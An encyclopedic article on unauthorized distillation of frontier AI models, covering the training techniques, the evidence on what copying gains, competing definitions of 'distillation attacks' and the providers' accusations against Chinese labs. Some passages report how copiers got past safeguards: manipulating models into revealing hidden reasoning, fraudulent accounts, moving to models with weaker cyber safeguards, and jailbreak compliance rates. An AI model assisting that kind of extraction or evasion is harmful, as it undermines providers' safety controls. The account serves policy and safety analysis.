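# Unauthorized distillation of frontier AI models and how providers respond

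## How a model is copied through its outputs

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used the technique for more than a decade, mostly on their own models, to turn a large, slow model into a small, cheap one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, made a second use possible, because anyone who can put questions to a company's model can save the replies and train a rival on them. The companies that sell access to the most capable ("frontier") models mostly forbid this and call it "adversarial" or "illicit" distillation, or a distillation attack. "Unauthorized distillation" is a more neutral term for distillation that the teacher's developer has forbidden.

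The copier gets everything it needs through the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. It doesn't need the teacher model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model has learned, which companies guard as trade secrets. How much a provider should worry depends on how much of a model's ability can be copied from its answers.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post in which the maker of Claude accused three Chinese labs of copying, describes the technique as legitimate and says leading developers routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions for customers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that wants a firmer government response, notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator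 into smaller versions with public weights and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for training custom versions of its models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the large developers' industry association, cites models small enough to run on a user's own device as another example. A license can also permit one company to distill another's model. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the US developer Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its model Inkling with text from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot.

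### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name. Hinton and his colleagues worked with classifiers, networks that sort an input such as a photograph into one of a fixed set of classes. They found that the probabilities a good classifier gives to the wrong classes are informative. A network that recognizes a BMW gives tiny probabilities to "garbage truck" and "carrot", but the probability for "garbage truck" is many times larger. An ordinary training label omits this difference because it names only the correct class.

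A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones become large enough to affect training. Take three classes, car, truck and carrot, and a teacher whose logits for some photograph are 6, 2 and −2. At $T=1$ its probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, which for training purposes is almost the bare label "car". At $T=4$ they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The student trains to reproduce these softened figures at the same temperature and, where the true label is available, to get that right as well. Its loss, the number that training pushes down, is a weighted sum of the two aims:

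$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + \lambda\,\big(-\log q_c^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probabilities, $q$ is the student's, and $c$ is the correct class; the superscript gives the temperature. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small $\lambda$. The corrections from softened targets shrink as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms steady when the temperature changes.

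Suppose the student's logits are 3, 1 and 1. At $T=4$, its probabilities are 45.2%, 27.4% and 27.4%. The sum in the first bracket is then 0.96, and its minimum is 0.83, reached when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Training on the label alone would push the truck and carrot scores down equally. The teacher's probabilities push the carrot score down about six times as hard as the truck score, so the student learns that trucks look more like cars than carrots do.

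On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained only on labels made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20 reduced its errors to 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number in that network, its bias against 3s, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

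### When only text comes back

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, it assigns each of tens of thousands of tokens a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Hinton's method needs those probabilities, but an API customer usually gets only the chosen tokens. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the strict sense is impossible through an API, and that "synthetic data" better describes what people now call distillation.

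What remains is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The copier starts from a base model, one that has already learned to continue text from much of the public internet. They assemble prompts, send them to the teacher, save the replies and usually throw out the bad ones. The student then processes each prompt together with the teacher's reply, and at every position training compares the student's prediction with the token that the reply actually contains. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ the loss is

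$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before position $t$. If the reply reads "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" and the student gives "Dodoma" a probability of 5%, that token adds 3.0 to the loss. At 90% it adds 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink the total over the whole collection.

The text still contains information about the hidden probabilities, because each token is drawn from them. A copier who could see only draws from the three-class teacher at $T=1$ would get "car" 98 times in 100 and "carrot" about once in 3,000. Over enough draws, the average loss approaches the loss against the probabilities themselves. A copier limited to text can therefore still learn the probabilities, but needs more examples to do so.

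### Four things to collect

Answers teach the student what a good reply looks like, along with whatever facts and skills the prompts happen to exercise.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that many models write before their answer, and it can teach a student model how to solve a problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's paper on its first well-known reasoning model, includes a competition problem whose answer is 12. A student would learn almost nothing from that number alone. In the trace, the model sets up the equations, rechecks a step that looks too simple, and substitutes 12 to see whether it works. Traces also provide much more text to train on. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's RLHF Book course estimates that a typical 2023 set of answers held 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt, while OpenThoughts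 3, a 2025 reasoning dataset, holds 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 8,000 per prompt. Many US developers now hide their models' traces because students can learn so much from them.

A student model learns from grades through reinforcement learning (RL) rather than imitation. The student makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek's version calculates each attempt's weight by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A few lines of code can grade a sum, but some tasks need a very capable model as the grader. CNAS gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language, where the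 grader must judge whether every feature survived. A copier may want to use the teacher to grade such tasks. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude for this kind of grading, among other things.

The value of using a frontier model to grade a student model's answers is disputed. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, calls graders in RL messy and the strongest models too expensive for the job. *DeepSeek-R1* partly supports him. The paper's main RL run, which used only rule-based scores, involved about 5.3 million attempts, and having a frontier model grade each one would be very expensive. But a copier can request fewer grades and train a scoring model on them. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness scorer on 66,000 pairs of replies that its own earlier model had judged. It used such scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with longer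 use the student learned to exploit the scorer's flaws.

The teacher can also write new tasks. The student can learn from a task only once someone has answered it or scored an attempt at it, but the set of tasks determines what the student practices. Lambert thinks finding prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set, especially prompts that come with a software environment where the student can later train with RL.

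### The first imitators

To train Stanford's Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had a teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, write both the tasks and the answers. They started with 175 examples written by people and had the teacher generate similar ones, which gave them 52,000 instructions with responses for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, took three hours on eight chips and cost under $100. In a blind comparison of the two models, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

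However, the judges were the five students on the team, and a blind preference test favors replies that look right, even if they are wrong. Alpaca wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and Taori and colleagues thought it invented facts more often than its teacher did.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Starting from a larger base model improved results, while adding more ChatGPT text barely helped.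 The imitation models had picked up a confident, well-organized style, and raters without expertise or much time missed the errors.

One experiment in the same paper showed that copying a narrow skill was feasible at a time when copying the whole model was not. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling a single benchmark of factual questions and trained on those alone. Accuracy on that benchmark rose steeply and came close to ChatGPT's.

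### What reasoning traces changed

DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 together with six smaller student models. This distillation was authorized, since DeepSeek owned the teacher and built the students from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. To create the training data, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times, kept only the correct attempts, and discarded those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. The full set has 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics, with an average length of 5,355 tokens and a total of about 4.3 billion. Creating it took 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The paper doesn't give the cost of training the students. DeepSeek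 trained each student on the data for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning.

On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, the student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of problems. Its teacher solved 79.8%, and GPT-4o, then a leading model without this kind of reasoning, solved 9.3%. Even the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this smallest student as better than the best closed models, but the paper's own scores are mixed, and copying worked better for some skills than for others. The student beat GPT-4o in mathematics and had a higher rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests (954 to 759). It scored lower than GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, another programming test (16.9% to 32.9%), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions (33.8% to 49.9%).

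Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how few training examples would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and obtained a reasoning trace for each from Google's Gemini, whose API still exposed traces at the time. They then selected 1,000 questions that two Qwen models had failed, covering 50 fields and favoring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU hours. That would cost about $14 at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU hour, excluding the base model, the tens of thousands of calls to Gemini and the experiments needed to find the recipe.

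The two papers used students of the same size and family, which allows a rough comparison of scores, in percent:

| Model | Copied examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with RL only | none | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
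| R1's 32B student | about 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 itself | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little. "Made to think longer" means that, while the model was answering, Muennighoff and colleagues used software to stop it from ending its reasoning and prompt it to reconsider. Current models far exceed these scores, so the comparison between rows is now more informative than the scores themselves.

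Careful selection of the traces made a large difference. A model trained on a random thousand of the same Gemini traces scored 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU hours and gave 53.3%, one more problem solved than with the chosen thousand. The traces' correctness mattered surprisingly little. Only 53.6% of the chosen traces reached the right answer, so a student model can evidently learn how to work at a problem from a failed attempt.

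Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student had already learned to reason from the vast amount of reasoning in its original training data, and that a thousand examples only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reuses the s1 experiment, states as a finding that reasoning is latent in the base model's weights. The experiment fits this idea well but doesn't establish it, because it didn't measure what the base model had seen, and training on 800 times as many examples still gave considerably higher accuracy.

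### What copying text leaves out

DeepSeek found that a small model improved more by copying a stronger model than through RL. It ran RL on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps and got 47.0% on AIME, while fine-tuning on R1's text achieved 72.6%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review from August, still reports this comparison. But distillation requires an existing model to produce the reasoning traces. R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through RL alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. Its training took 101,000 GPU hours and cost about $202,000. DeepSeek's team concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the existing level may take stronger base models and more RL.

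Part of the reason is that the student trains on the teacher's text. A teacher's traces show only situations the teacher got into, so when the student makes its own mistake early in a problem, it ends up in a situation the examples don't cover. RL trains the student on its own attempts, including the mistakes. A copier cannot buy those attempts from another company's model, and Interconnects points out that generating them uses most of the compute in RL.

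Copied traces and RL also depend on each other. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same score, so the student learns nothing from it. Fine-tuning on a good teacher's traces makes some attempts succeed, and RL can then take over. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distilled data as valuable for this cold start but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert also thinks the benefit comes in fine-tuning, above all when a developer enters a field where it has no data of its own, and expects it to shrink as RL accounts for more of a model's final performance. CNAS argues instead that the gains compound, because each copied improvement lets RL start from a higher point. These views are compatible on the mechanism but differ on the size of the head start, which public experiments on models of current size do not settle.

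The base model also limits what training can achieve. DeepSeek's early RL runs on models of 7 and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, while its larger models improved a great deal. After distillation on the same 800,000 examples, Llama-3.3-70B scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below a Qwen model half its size, though it did better on science questions. A strong teacher cannot make up for the lack of a strong base model, which is close to what Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023.

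The strongest teacher is also not always the best one. Researchers have seen students get worse after training on a particular teacher's output, and Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to switch to stronger teachers because a smaller model often turns out to teach best. He also points to a newer method, on-policy distillation, which combines the two kinds of training by having the student generate text and the teacher score each token. This usually requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens. Hinton's method also used the teacher's probabilities, which an API normally withholds. Developers can use on-policy distillation with their own models and with models whose weights are public.

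## Deciding when copying is an attack

Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on text generated by an OpenAI model, DeepSeek trained six small models on text generated by its own R1, and Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's text and train on it. The training step is much the same in all three cases, so anyone who calls only the last one an attack must base that judgment on something else: the lack of permission, the fraud, the scale, the secrecy, or the copier's competition with the original model's owner. Developers disagree about which of these matters, and the choice determines who else counts as an attacker.

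### Three definitions

A February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorized distillation from adversarial distillation. It describes authorized distillation as happening inside one company or under an open model's permissive license. Adversarial distillation "often" involves covert or indirect access and "often" breaks the developer's terms. Since the brief requires neither, the distinction depends on the phrase "malicious actors", which it uses throughout and never defines. The brief also doesn't account for a customer who distills a closed model with the provider's written consent.

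Anthropic's February post called distillation illicit when competitors use it to acquire another lab's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reserved the term "illicit distillation" for copying that is secret, industrial in scale and done without the developer's permission. Such copying typically involves fraud, but the definition doesn't require it and no longer mentions competition. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from October, keeps the scale and secrecy but puts more emphasis on the consequence that the copier gets frontier capabilities without building safeguards to match.

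OpenAI has defined "adversarial distillation" both broadly and narrowly. In September, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* applied the term to any "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's output, including its reasoning, to build or improve another model. This covers open and honest copying as well as secret copying. OpenAI narrowed the definition in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), an article in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now objects to people who use another company's outputs without permission to build a similarly capable model and then release it without equivalent safeguards.

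Read literally, that definition doesn't cover a copier who adds good safeguards. OpenAI explains its objection in terms of safety, but the usage policy it put into force the same day restricts competition, so it covers such a copier too. The policy forbids using OpenAI's models or their outputs to build a substitute for them, whether by writing training data, creating tasks, grading answers or selecting data. The ban also applies to people who do this for someone else and to people who train no model themselves.

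All three organizations rely to some degree on permission, and the provider decides what it permits. A provider can make more distillers unauthorized by editing its terms, so "unauthorized" is a useful description but a weak basis for moral judgment.

### Four cases

One case is a lab that reaches a model through a network of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic describes proxy services that open accounts under false identities, pay with stolen cards and use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. All three definitions fit this case, given OpenAI's condition about safeguards. But the fraud would be wrong even if nobody trained a model, because the owner of a stolen key is a victim whatever the thief does with it. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September is less clear-cut. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI acknowledged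 the operators had not broken its encryption or compromised a database. They had manipulated its models into revealing protected reasoning, the traces that OpenAI keeps from users, in a coordinated way that violated its terms.

In the next case, a startup signs up under its own name, pays its bills and breaks its contract by training a competing product on the replies. Anthropic's September definition excludes this, because the startup hides nothing and is unlikely to reach industrial scale. OpenAI's September wording includes it, and under the Forum's definition it depends on whether the founders count as malicious. Anthropic's definition makes more sense here, because the provider knows who the customer is and can warn it, close its account or sue it without needing to call it an attacker.

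An academic who trains an open model on API outputs and publishes the method is even further from the usual idea of an attack. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the Olmo models, which he helped build, learned from a mix of open and closed models. Whether such work lacks permission depends on whether a research model "competes" with a commercial one. But a well-meant project can still produce the copy that is hardest to control, because once the weights are public, anyone can train away the safeguards the academic added. Most academic models pose little risk because they are weak.

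The hardest case is a lab that buys logged conversations. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Applications and routing services between the users and Claude had logged and sold them. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation pipeline, but a lab that only bought transcripts would have sent Claude no requests, opened no fake accounts and accepted no terms. Anthropic nevertheless treats the purchase as part of illicit distillation. OpenAI's September wording covers this case most naturally because it concerns the use of outputs, regardless of how they were obtained.

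Users have the clearest complaint in this last case. Anthropic says proxy services often save users' conversations without their knowledge or consent. Whether the buyer owes the provider anything depends on who, if anyone, has legal rights in a model's outputs.

### Abilities that spread without their safeguards

The providers' main argument for treating copying as more than a commercial matter has five steps:

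1. A frontier model can do dangerous things, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping with work on pathogens.
2. Its provider limits this, partly by training the model to refuse and partly through outside controls such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and replies), identity checks and bans.
3. A copier who trains on the model's outputs acquires some of the ability.
4. The copier doesn't acquire the limits.
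5. The copier releases the student, and someone uses it to do harm that they could not otherwise have done.

Part of the fourth step can be settled without an experiment. Classifiers and identity checks run on the provider's servers, outside the model, so training a student model on copied text cannot reproduce them. The student could inherit only the trained refusals.

The most detailed evidence for the third step comes from an OpenAI experiment that 日本時事新聞 describes. OpenAI had an "Astra-class" teacher, its newest generation, do programming and defensive security work. It then trained the same starting model in two ways, once on the teacher's full reasoning traces and once on the reasoning summaries that users see, and gave both students a little reinforcement learning. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components,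 and on a second security benchmark, SEC-bench Pro. With the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens, the scores in percent were:

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after RL | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after RL | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With only about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed after RL, and the student trained on summaries led by 18.0% to 13.6%. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of full traces, even from permitted work, can teach skills that extend beyond the original task. But the reported scores compare only students trained on copied text, so they don't show how much of either result came from distillation.

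Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its September report. It says its own research found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and cyber even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The proposed explanation is that general reasoning drives performance on almost every task, so a model trained on copied mathematics and code also gains some ability in other subjects. If so, a provider can't keep dangerous abilities from spreading by blocking dangerous topics. Published results make some spillover plausible. For example, R1's student models trained largely on mathematics but also improved on science questions. But Anthropic didn't identify the student model or give a dataset size or score, so outsiders can't judge whether the gain would matter to someone planning an attack.

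Some copiers pursue the dangerous skills directly. According to Anthropic, before the Chinese developer Zhipu released its own GLM-5.3, it tried to use Claude Fable, a model with strengthened cyber safeguards, to solve security challenges. Zhipu gave up and moved to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute later found GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code. The timing fits the providers' argument, although a new version can improve for many reasons.

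### What happens to refusals

Student models are often less safe after distillation. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 on five standard sets of safety prompts. It found a systematic loss of safety, whether the models reasoned at length or answered quickly. DeepSeek chose most of the training examples for correct reasoning, so they probably included few requests that called for a refusal.

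*DART* (2026) found a similar loss in a narrower setting, where a student model had to learn when to treat demographic groups differently in answering a question. The student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated restraints that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper offers a hypothesis for others to test, that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge of a task but drop implicit limits on behavior.

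Deliberately copying a model's refusals doesn't always help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three open models on the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. They wanted the students to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) in many languages, but the training made the students less safe.

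A developer who wants a safe student can still train one, or at least a safer one. *DART* added stages to audit and repair its student, which ended up more accurate than the baseline model (68.8% against 39.0%) and less toxic. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher so far toward caution that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student learned the teacher's safety behavior without its excessive refusals. *SafeSteer* used on-policy distillation, which a copier can't normally do with a closed model but can do with a cautious version of its own model.

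Safety training can make a model less useful, which gives a competitive lab a reason to skimp on it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two published safety training methods on R1's student with 7 billion weights. With either method, the model passed every test in which the harmful request was explicit, but it was less reliable when it had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with one method and 41.2% with the other. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% safety gain for an R1 student trained on another model's data, but the student's reasoning became notably worse. Models trained on refusals they had generated themselves kept their reasoning ability. Copying a model for its abilities therefore loses the safeguards by default, but a developer with access to the weights can do much to restore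 them.

### Copying or careless release

DeepSeek had every right to distill R1, but the student models still became less safe. Permission doesn't change what a student model learns, so a provider that distills its own model also has to train the smaller one to behave safely. The safety argument against unauthorized distillers therefore assumes that they won't do this training.

Unsafe behavior in a distilled model can also come from its base model. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied student models trained on the safety reasoning of stronger models. The students remained less safe than their teachers, and some kept unsafe behaviors from their base models even after learning the teachers' way of reasoning.

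*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests that a model trained to imitate another's reasoning may learn to produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully function as deliberation. In a Llama model distilled from R1, the decision to refuse depended on the opening sentence of the reasoning trace, while in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B it developed gradually. The two models also differ in size, maker and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of copying.

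US government tests have the same limitation. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. This is good evidence that capable models with weak safeguards are in circulation, but not that distillation weakened those safeguards. As R1-Zero showed, DeepSeek can train a model to reason without copied traces, and it could have put the same weak safeguards on a model trained without any distillation.

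Releasing a capable model without adequate safeguards directly causes the harm, and distillation contributes by making such a model arrive sooner or cost less. If copying saves a lab a year, preventing it gives defenders a year to fix software and prepare, but if it saves only a few weeks, the safety benefit is small. A safety standard for released models would address the harm more directly, and would also cover a US company that published a dangerous model of its own. In practice, though, the US government can't impose such a standard on a lab in Beijing, whereas a US provider can make its own model harder to copy.

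Another security argument applies even if every copier installs excellent safeguards. CNAS warns that frontier models will make intrusions by groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has embedded itself in critical US infrastructure, faster and harder to detect, and that each generation of distilled models locks in gains for China's AI industry. A Chinese model that refused every dangerous request from the public could still serve the Chinese state. But this argument is about China, so it is no reason to call a startup in California or an academic in Edinburgh an attacker.

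### The case that everyone does it

In *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects mainly to the terminology. He grants that some Chinese labs jailbreak APIs and disguise who they are, and that no one should be able to extract information that a developer chose to withhold. But he would call this "jailbreaking or abuse", because he thinks naming it after distillation taints a technique that most smaller developers need. Providers' terms generally forbid customers from building competing language models, but providers had rarely enforced them. Lambert knows of only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which a provider restricted a company's accounts. He thinks most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have probably distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree.

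Lambert also describes a case that none of the definitions handles well. A developer uses a GPT model to create data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, runs the program on a large collection of documents, and trains a new model on the result. Lambert asks whether the last model is "distilled from GPT". A broad definition would make a large share of the industry's models suspect, including Nvidia's Nemotron, which by his account owes much to Chinese open models. He fears that hasty rules would most hurt Western academics and small companies, who would lose the open Chinese models they build on and have no immediate substitute. Lambert builds open models and so has a stake in this, but his claims about common practice also implicate his own side, since he admits that Olmo is partly distilled from closed models.

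The best-known confirmation came from Elon Musk, who testified under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had ever distilled technology from OpenAI. "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies," Musk answered. Asked whether that meant yes, he said "Partly." According to TechRound, which cites Reuters, he later called it standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. Checking a model against a rival's is much milder than training on the rival's answers, and Musk had an obvious interest in making the two sound alike. Still, his testimony shows that a leading US developer did some of what US companies condemn in Chinese ones. Semafor described distillation as common but "less and less accepted". Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had used the same defense in talks that July, calling distillation a standard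 technique.

The providers can reply that they never condemned distillation itself, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the Forum all describe as a legitimate tool. Nothing in Musk's testimony suggests that xAI used stolen cards or harvested strangers' conversations. This reply answers the Chinese defense when a company used fraud. It is much weaker against a company that only broke the terms of service, because providers have little ground for calling the next violation an attack when they seldom enforced the rule and their US rivals ignored it.

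Lambert also repeats a strategic objection from the writer Kevin Xu. Labs that depend on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off could make them stronger competitors in the long run. Nobody has tested this, and DeepSeek's success with reinforcement learning suggests that at least one such lab already has them.

### The charge of hypocrisy

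The companies that complain of copying also trained their models on other people's work without asking. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both trained on copyrighted material and face lawsuits over it. When Google called distillation of its Gemini models intellectual property theft, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* added "yes, you read that right" to its report of the complaint about data theft. An author whose books helped train a chatbot and a lab whose chatbot helped train a rival have much the same complaint, that someone made a cheaper substitute from their output without paying them.

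One reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that distillers accept a contract and then break it, while a company that collects public web pages often signs nothing. That distinguishes some cases, but not that of someone who buys logged conversations, who signed nothing either. Another reply is that a company's past conduct doesn't justify defrauding it, let alone defrauding the businesses whose keys the copiers stole. Whether the argument about safeguards is sound also doesn't depend on who trained on what. The charge does weaken the claim of theft. A developer that defends learning from published text as fair has to explain why learning from its own model's text is stealing. It can answer that it forbade the copying, but many authors could say the same about their work.

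## Establishing who copied and what it gained them

The companies that complain of copying hold most of the evidence for it. OpenAI and Anthropic can see which accounts sent which requests, who paid and from where, but they mostly publish totals. The accused labs know what they trained on and have said very little. Outsiders can therefore list the accusations much more easily than they can test them. Even a lab that certainly copied may have gained little from it.

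### The accusations so far

The first case involved DeepSeek. In January 2025, days after the company released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, went further and told Fox News there was "substantial evidence", according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks published any evidence.

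OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to Computer Weekly. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had observed suspect accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that those employees had written code to access US models. According to The Decoder, Google complained the same week that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, but did not name a culprit.

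Anthropic was the first to give totals lab by lab. On February 23 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, and DeepSeek, the lab that had caused the alarm, for about 1%. In June, Anthropic told senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). SCSP, a US policy group, dates that activity to between April 22 and June 5 in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web version of its October report.

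The US government then made accusations too. In July the White House accused Moonshot of covert distillation, a week after the company released Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot ranked behind only two American ones, according to Quartz (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The same month, Anthropic named seven labs, and OpenAI described a campaign whose "core cluster" it traced to people working for Moonshot.

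| Accuser | Lab | Period | Exchanges | Target | Stated basis of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Feb. 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | No count | Outputs of US models | Accounts associated with employees |
| Google, Feb. 2026 | Unnamed | Not given | 100,000+ | Gemini's reasoning traces | No lab named |
| Anthropic, Feb. 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000+ | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
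| Anthropic, Feb. 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million+ | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata matching senior staff's public profiles |
| Anthropic, Feb. 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million+ | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing against public product plans |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | Apr. 22–June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million+ | Software engineering, agents, long tasks | Operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab |
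| Anthropic, Sept. 2026 | Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million+ | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks | "High confidence", grounds not itemized |
| Anthropic, Sept. 2026 | Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million+ | Reasoning traces, answers for its own customers | As above |
| Anthropic, Sept. 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million+ | Reasoning traces, answers for its own customers | As above |
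| Anthropic, Sept. 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million+ | Reasoning traces, data cleaning, grading, cyber skills | As above |
| Anthropic, Sept. 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in Mar. and Apr. 2026 | 400,000+ | Coding sessions, grading | As above |
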